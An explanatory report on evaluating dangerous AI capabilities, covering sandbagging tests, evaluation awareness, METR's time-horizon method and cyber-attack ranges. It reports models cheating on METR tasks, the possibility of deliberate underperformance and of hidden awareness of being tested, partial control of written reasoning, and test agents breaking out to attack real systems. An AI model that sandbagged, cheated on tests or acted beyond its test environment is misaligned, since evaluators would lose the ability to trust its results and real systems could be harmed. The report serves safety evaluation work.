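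An attacker needs no special skill to use a larger token budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with up to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving, but continuing a session eventually helped less than starting new ones.

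A larger token budget does not always raise scores. All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget, and AISI notes that some METR results suggest the gains may not continue on all software tasks. As a practical check, McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak if the score at the token limit is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On Terminal-Bench, every model was still improving faster than that at 10 million tokens. They add that even weak growth does not rule out larger gains with another scaffold.

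### Refusals and broken tasks

Refusals can determine whether a model's score reaches a threshold. OpenAI has a threshold of 80% on a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. It reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65%, but 83.8% if every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer counted as correct. If the model had fully answered those questions, its score would probably have been between the two, since it would have got some of them wrong. If it had done as well on them as on the rest, it would have scored about 80%, the same as the threshold.

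This kind of range is easy to calculate for separate questions. In an agentic test, a refusal at an early step also leaves the later steps untested, so counting the whole task as a success is a much cruder estimate. Testing a version of the model that does not refuse gives better evidence.

A broken task can look like one that is beyond a model's ability, especially if it is meant to be hard. *Benchmarks as Software* found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 19 of those were rated hard. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. Agents had passed five of the tasks at most 15% of the time, but passed each of them more than half the time after repairs that were mainly to the grader. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the repaired version. The faults had therefore hidden more of the ability of strong models, and these are the models that a developer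 is most likely to need to argue cannot do something.

Twelve of the 28 tasks had broken after release because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed. Such changes could weaken an argument that a model cannot do something, even if nobody edited the benchmark. Rerunning the reference solution before each evaluation catches this type of fault. OpenAI found that some problems in OPQA, one of its tests of AI self-improvement, also could not be solved under the test conditions, and it replaced the test for GPT-5.6.

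### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Unlike a refusal, it is meant to look like an honest failure, so evaluators cannot detect it from the score alone. They can test for it by giving a model a reason to do badly and checking whether its score falls. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's accuracy did not drop. This result is evidence only about the incentive Apollo used. A model might respond to other incentives, or it might not believe that the one in the test was real.

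Another approach is to argue that the model could not hide its abilities even if it tried. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument of this type for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind claims that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and a good understanding of its own situation. It uses simpler stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these. The reviewers thought the case was unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of the ways it might be wrong.

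If the claim about stealth is right, undetected sandbagging is also unlikely. But the evidence for that claim is low scores on tests of stealth and awareness, and a model good enough at hiding its abilities could deliberately fail those tests too. Checking for this requires another kind of evidence, such as records of the model's reasoning or knowledge of how the developer trained it.

### Models that recognise a test

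Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It need not lead to sandbagging, because a model that recognises a test may still perform as well as it can. Researchers look for evaluation awareness in three ways, and each measures something slightly different.

Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test measures whether it can tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models transcripts from 413 test runs and 333 real interactions, and scored how well each model told the two apart, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's models, the newest scored highest. Some of this depends on the choice of transcripts, since all the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use. Li and colleagues treat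 the results as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, but this assumes that the model answers honestly.

Reading a model's reasoning shows how often it mentions a test unprompted, and the rates vary widely. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card in which the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which ran six open models on an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of test awareness. In Apollo's samples, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that its alignment was being tested 16% of the time, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. AISI found rates of 3.2% and 9% for Sol in two tests of whether it would sabotage safety research. A low rate is weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested, because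 it can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo warns that the fall from 43% to 16% could mean either that Sol is less aware or that its awareness is harder to see.

**Examining a model's internal activity** avoids relying on what the model writes. Researchers have found patterns in several open models that distinguish tests from real use, and strengthening or suppressing such patterns changed safety-relevant behaviour. This is the best evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour, but outside researchers can rarely examine closed models this way.

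There is much less evidence that recognising a test lowers capability scores. A model that thinks nothing is at stake might work carelessly, as OpenAI points out, but it might also use its knowledge of the test to cheat, which would raise the score. Models also misjudge what a test is for. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. Test awareness therefore weakens the case that a model behaves safely more than the case that it lacks an ability. It could become a more serious problem for capability tests if models learned both to identify a danger threshold and to try to score below it.

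### Safety margins and other replies

OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that its evaluations are a lower bound on what a model might do, and that fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could reveal more. It nevertheless concludes that the models are below the Critical level. One way to reconcile these statements is with a safety margin. If *s* is the measured score, *T* the threshold and *g* the most that better elicitation could plausibly add, the developer needs

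$$s + g < T$$

In one test, the model predicts which altered versions of AAV, a virus used to deliver genes, will assemble properly. Sol scored 0.529, below OpenAI's threshold for concern of 0.600. This is evidence that Sol cannot reach the threshold only if better elicitation would add less than 0.071. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same, 0.528, which is mildly reassuring, though similar testing could have understated both models' abilities. A developer can estimate the gain from better elicitation, *g*, by testing several budgets and scaffolds, but these tests cannot rule out a better method that nobody has tried.

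METR used a margin in another way for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks. It then estimated that the new model could complete tasks 162 minutes long half the time, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged this to be a small step along the existing trend. This reasoning works for one small step, but several in a row can use up the original margin.

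Margins can also come from comparing models of different sizes. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the Critical cyber level, and applied that conclusion to the smaller Terra and Luna because they did worse on other cyber tests. This is usually reasonable, but a model that is weaker on average can be stronger at a particular task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

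**Testing a version without refusals** removes one possible cause of a low score. OpenAI gave a "railfree" version of Sol to METR and to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Such a version can still score low because of a poor scaffold or a small budget, or because the model fails on purpose.

Fine-tuning a model for the task can reduce refusals and make up for poor prompts. It may also make deliberate failure harder to sustain, since the training rewards success. But fine-tuning can teach an ability as well as reveal one, so Li and colleagues used prompting instead to avoid overestimating what the models could do. This concern matters less for a model whose weights are public or could be stolen, because an attacker could do the same training.

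Reading transcripts shows why an agent failed. In OpenAI's hardest cyber test, Sol found promising faults in widely used software but did not turn them into a complete attack. OpenAI attributes this mainly to poor judgement about which faults to pursue, and that explanation is stronger evidence of inability than a score of zero alone. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

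This method depends on the model writing down the relevant reasoning. AISI found that Sol could partly control its written reasoning but could not yet reliably hide a subtle strategy. Without written reasoning, Sol could handle maths problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 for GPT-5.5. Such a short limit makes elaborate hidden planning less likely, but evaluators will have to keep measuring that limit.

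**Attestations by the developer** cover facts that outsiders cannot test, such as how the company trained the model. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, and METR says the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An outside evaluator cannot fully verify the answers, and the developer may not know about a problem that makes the measurements misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

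### When models pass the tests

All these replies are defenses of low scores as evidence, but on many tests the best models no longer score low. After models had mastered most of its previous set of hacking challenges, OpenAI built its current set of 63 from ones that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the current set. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 passed nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

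AISI keeps that limit because, without it, success rates are too high to estimate the length of tasks the models can handle. It acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold artificially lower the scores. Testing this way is sensible for comparing models and tracking progress, but a developer could not use the scores to argue that a model lacks an ability.

A high score on an easy test of a dangerous ability removes one reason for thinking a model isn't dangerous, but it does not show that the model is. The developer then needs a harder test, a study of how much the model helps people in practice, or safeguards that work even if the model has the ability.

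OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High for biological risks and applied safeguards. The models exceeded its thresholds on three of four tests for the High level, though the company thinks two of those three may be saturated. On the fourth, which involves correcting faulty laboratory protocols, Sol scored 43.5%, well below the threshold of 54%. OpenAI did not use that result to argue that the model lacked the ability, though it said that laboratory studies with people might eventually change how it classifies the models.

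## Task length as a measure of autonomy: METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Percentage scores give little indication of how large a job a model could do by itself, and a score of 90% on an easy benchmark is hard to compare with 40% on a difficult one. METR's estimates rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Evaluators use these estimates to judge whether a model could act autonomously in dangerous ways, for example by carrying out AI research without people.

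### How METR calculates it

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has four steps:

1. **Time people on the tasks.** METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out a shell script from four file names. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If METR has no usable times, an expert or researcher estimates the length.
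2. **Run the agent on the same tasks.** It attempts each task several times, usually eight in the original study, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. **Fit a curve** of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. **Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.**

The curve is a logistic function:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

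Here *p*(*t*) is the predicted success rate on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the predicted success rate is one half), and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures tasks by how long a person would need to do them, although people often take it to mean how long a model can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Each task also has to be a single piece of work, so solving a thousand separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

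A model with a two-hour horizon may have a success rate far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate *p*:

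$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80%, the fraction in brackets is 1/4, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.58$$

With this slope, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve then gives these lengths:

| Success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 33% | 16 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
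| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.1 seconds |

The last two rows are not believable as measurements. The shortest task takes a person one second, so no task is short enough to test the 99.9% figure. The 99% figure is also very sensitive to the slope. If the 80% horizon were 54 minutes instead of 27, the 99% horizon would be over a minute, about ten times as long. An error of that size is possible, because METR (2026) found in a March review of its modelling that other reasonable curves could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons.

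Because the curve has only two parameters, results on easy tasks also affect the estimate for hard ones. In the Opus 4.6 data, METR changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed the 50% line at a longer task length.

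According to METR's January note on the method's limitations (2026), measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could contain errors. If 2% were broken, no model could pass 99% at any length, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. A company that needs 99% reliability therefore can't conclude that Opus 4.5 is reliable on seven-second tasks or unreliable on longer ones.

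### Too few long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model mostly fails to find the length at which the model starts to fail, and it has been running out of them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The next month, METR (2026) described even the larger set as "nearly saturated" in a progress report. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are longer than that, and none takes more than 30 hours.

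The confidence intervals are correspondingly wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Its lower end is close to the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the chart can't show how much better the newer model is.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the drop comes from removing RE-Bench, a small group of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the influence of a few tasks. The January expansion of the task set also changed the results, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55%, lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, and raising Opus 4.5's from 289 minutes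 to 320.

Errors in the human completion times matter most for the best models. METR thinks four-fifths of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. Many of the longest listed times are probably overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of models that pass those tasks. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

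METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this in March 2026 reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and it generally raises 80% horizons. The figures of 289 and 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 date from before the correction, so the model's true slope is probably somewhat steeper than the one calculated above.

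*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, is based on tests of public models. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement. METR staff did not consider any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research involves a lot of this kind of judgement, so a long horizon on automatically graded tasks could overstate how much of that research a model can do.

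### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, shows how little a horizon can mean when a model cheats. Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. Three ways of scoring those attempts gave these results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
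| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Even under the strictest treatment, the interval extends to 40 hours, which is longer than any task in the set.

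METR nevertheless judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, which made a sudden leap unlikely. Together, these led METR to believe that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks.

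The trend is weak evidence on its own, because an evaluation is supposed to catch a model that departs from it. The benchmark scores could reveal such a departure, but OpenAI supplied them. Still, a rough estimate may be enough, because fully automating AI research is such a demanding standard. Later data from inside OpenAI also fit METR's judgement, since people were still doing much of the work several months after the evaluation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

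METR's confidentiality agreement with OpenAI also affects how much weight outsiders can give to METR's conclusion. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning, but its communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR had an informal understanding that these reviewers would check only for confidential material, and it could freely publish anything that relied only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Even if OpenAI never uses that right, readers can't know whether a less favourable judgement would have been published.

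METR had different terms for its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. These terms were better than those for Sol because readers know that important evidence is missing, but readers still can't check METR's reasoning.

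### Criticisms and METR's replies

Many critics object to the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace human workers. He draws on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program can grade every task, no task involves other agents, and few limit the agent's resources or penalize its mistakes.

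Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved over time at a similar rate on both. This supports the trend more than it supports any particular horizon. METR also accepts that horizons vary by kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, likewise treats the results as summaries of one benchmark rather than fixed properties of a model.

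Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In the original study, 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded, and METR used only the times from those. Counting the failures as evidence that a task takes longer would have raised the task lengths, and therefore the horizons. METR left the failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

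Familiarity with the code makes a larger difference. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a small set of METR's own software issues. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or freelancer two hours. If those ratios apply more widely, an agent with a two-hour horizon might match only 7 to 24 minutes of an experienced maintainer's work.

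The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He praises the care that went into the tasks but calls the premise that human time measures difficulty flawed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this premise using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time.

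Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in measured horizons. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes mainly complicates comparisons among older models, because recent ones have 50% horizons well beyond it.

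The 50% standard has also been criticized. In May 2026, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it is a low and arbitrary bar that does not address reliability, the main weakness of generative AI. METR agrees that nobody should delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Its main reply is that the trend is similar at a higher standard. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207 days for 50% horizons.

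Extrapolating the trend has drawn the sharpest recent criticism. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such projections greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He relies on internal company data, including OpenAI's.

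Part of the gap may come from timing people with different levels of experience with the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, work that takes them two to four hours could take METR's contractors 10 to 72 hours, using the ratios from METR's own issues. But a constant difference would not explain why OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the projections, which is the other half of Naam's argument.

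METR is more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. If a set of tasks is unusually easy for AI, it raises the estimates for all models together, and much of that error cancels out when calculating the slope. The slope still depends partly on the tasks. For models released since 2024, horizons doubled every 109 days on the original set and every 89 days on the enlarged one. METR is also wary of talking about horizons of months or years. All its tasks are self-contained, while most projects of that length involve working with other people, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean.

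### Safety claims it can support

The time horizon is best as evidence of how fast models are improving, which helps a developer decide how often to repeat its safety tests. Suppose a model's horizon is a quarter of the length that the developer considers dangerous. If horizons double every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, new models will reach that length in about nine months. At the 89-day rate, they will reach it in about six.

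Once evaluators have ruled out cheating, a long time horizon can also support the argument that a model has crossed a threshold for more caution. A model that often completes software tasks that take a person a full day has enough autonomy to justify closer testing and probably stronger safeguards. The same applies whether the estimate is 8 hours or 16, so the exact number matters little.

An inability argument needs an upper limit on a model's time horizon, and METR can supply one only for models that fail many of its longer tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max met that condition. Its interval ended at 350 minutes, and the set included longer tasks. Sol did not meet it, so METR had to rely on other evidence. Noise in the human times probably makes the best models look more capable than they are, which errs on the side of caution. Counting cheating as failure can make models look less capable than they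 are.

The time horizon is not evidence of how well an agent can help build biological weapons or persuade people, because METR's tasks don't test those abilities. A horizon for cyberattacks has to be measured separately, on cyberattack tasks. The time horizon also doesn't measure how an agent behaves when it fails. If two agents have the same 12-hour horizon, one might stop and ask for help when it fails, while the other might delete the database.

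## Cyber tests and danger thresholds

In September 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. It was the first model the company had placed there. OpenAI drew on several kinds of test, which differ in how much of a real attack they include.

### Puzzles, exploits and simulated networks

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the agent must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 narrow tasks of this general kind. A data analyst could solve the easiest, and the hardest are for people with ten or more years in security. Each puzzle is built around a flaw, so the agent knows there is one to find, and nobody is defending the system.

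Each puzzle also tests only a few skills. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they must do them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that isolated tests underestimate the risk, but a test that misses these failures should make a model look more capable than it is.

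Exploit benchmarks use flaws from real software. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it, and has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, ending with the ability to run any code the attacker likes. The agent makes five attempts at each flaw and gets full credit if any one of them reaches that final stage. ExploitBench leaves out the work of finding the flaw, as well as the browser's other layers of defence. (EVMbench, by contrast, tests finding and exploiting separately.)

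A **cyber range** is a simulated network that the agent attacks from one end to the other. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database, using standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens. The attack has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones, including stealing passwords and moving from one computer to another. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

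Ranges test whether an agent can sustain a long attack, but they leave out the people and software that would try to stop it, which is why RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to cyber evaluations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The agent also starts inside a network that AISI built to be breakable, while a real attacker has to get in first and may find no usable flaw.

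### Results on The Last Ones

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July, OpenAI published AISI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished it in 7 of 10 attempts.

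With so few attempts, the usual formula for a confidence interval is inaccurate, but the exact limits are easy to define. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=3}^{10}\binom{10}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{10-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{10}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{10-i}=0.025$$

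Solving these gives 6.7% and 65.2%. The same method gives the other intervals:

| Model | Attempts that finished | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's first result for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10, and OpenAI's July card gives the same figure. The intervals are so wide that the discrepancy hardly matters.

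Three successes are enough to show that Mythos Preview can finish the attack. Even if its true success rate were only 6.7%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, and ten attempts at that price would cost about $850. On a real network, though, an early failure might alert the defenders.

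The results do not show how often the model would succeed, because AISI would need almost 100 attempts to estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. The scores of 3 and 6 alone also do not show that the newer version is better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would differ by at least 3 in about a quarter of comparisons. Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

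Failures on a range can be hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. AISI also notes that when an agent stalls, the record of completed steps does not show whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

Repeated runs on one range cannot show how an agent would do on a different network. GPT-5.6 Sol did not finish another of AISI's ranges, Doing Life, in any of 10 attempts, although it reached step 21 of 23 in three of them. AISI considers the two ranges similar in overall difficulty, but Doing Life has antivirus software on every computer and older, less secure protocols switched off. The gap between 7 and 0 is too large to put down to chance. These basic defences may explain it, though the two networks also differ in other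 ways. Newer OpenAI models have since solved AISI's hardest attack simulation, according to Mathur, but with the error that gave them too much access at the start.

This evidence fits AISI's judgment that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone told it to and it already had access. AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

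### How OpenAI defines High and Critical

OpenAI treats a model as High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. A model could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

A model is Critical if it can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

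OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

Neither definition includes a score, and no single test could determine how many systems count as "many". In July, OpenAI used capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench for the High level and VulnLMP for Critical. VulnLMP is the search for flaws in widely used software in which Sol never completed an attack.

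### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A month later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. The statement gave no scores. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as "preliminary". On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the threshold.

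Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different known flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control far more often than Sol on these, and also used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). On another internal test, made up almost entirely of zero-days, Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges and Sol solved one.

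These scores show that Astra was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but most of the benchmarks test only part of what the Critical definition requires. OpenAI's expert-led tests come closer to testing all of it. Staff gave Astra a goal, the source code and some common tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. Astra could use the web and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

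Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the defences in the public version. At their request, Astra adapted its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

Extending these results to "many" critical systems took judgement, because the card describes complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system. Results were more mixed on FrontierCyber, an outside test that uses real software and devices without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, up from 34 for Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra exploited a browser in this test, the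 sandbox that normally contains such an attack was switched off.

The two sets of results can both be right. OpenAI's tests show that Astra can defeat a hardened target at least once, which a later failure on another target does not disprove. Irregular's results suggest that it cannot do so reliably across many targets, though its tests had no public internet access and may not have drawn out everything the model could do. On a strict reading of "many", OpenAI's published evidence falls somewhat short of proof. Treating the model as Critical was still sensible, given how much harm could result from wrongly rating it below Critical.

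OpenAI had taken precautions before it made that judgement. On 7 August, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing. Waiting until September would have left a possibly Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. But the company's two-week pause in some training was a response to both the test results and the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

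OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite the Critical finding, but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. By then, the release depended mainly on evidence about the safeguards. In one set of tests with prompts designed to get around the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch requests the model did not refuse.

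### When tests reached real systems

Agents under test reached real systems several times in 2026. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) described two cases at outside testers. AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access, found 19 events in which models from two companies acted outside the simulated networks. At Irregular, a configuration mistake left a test connected to the internet when it was supposed to be isolated, and a model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target.

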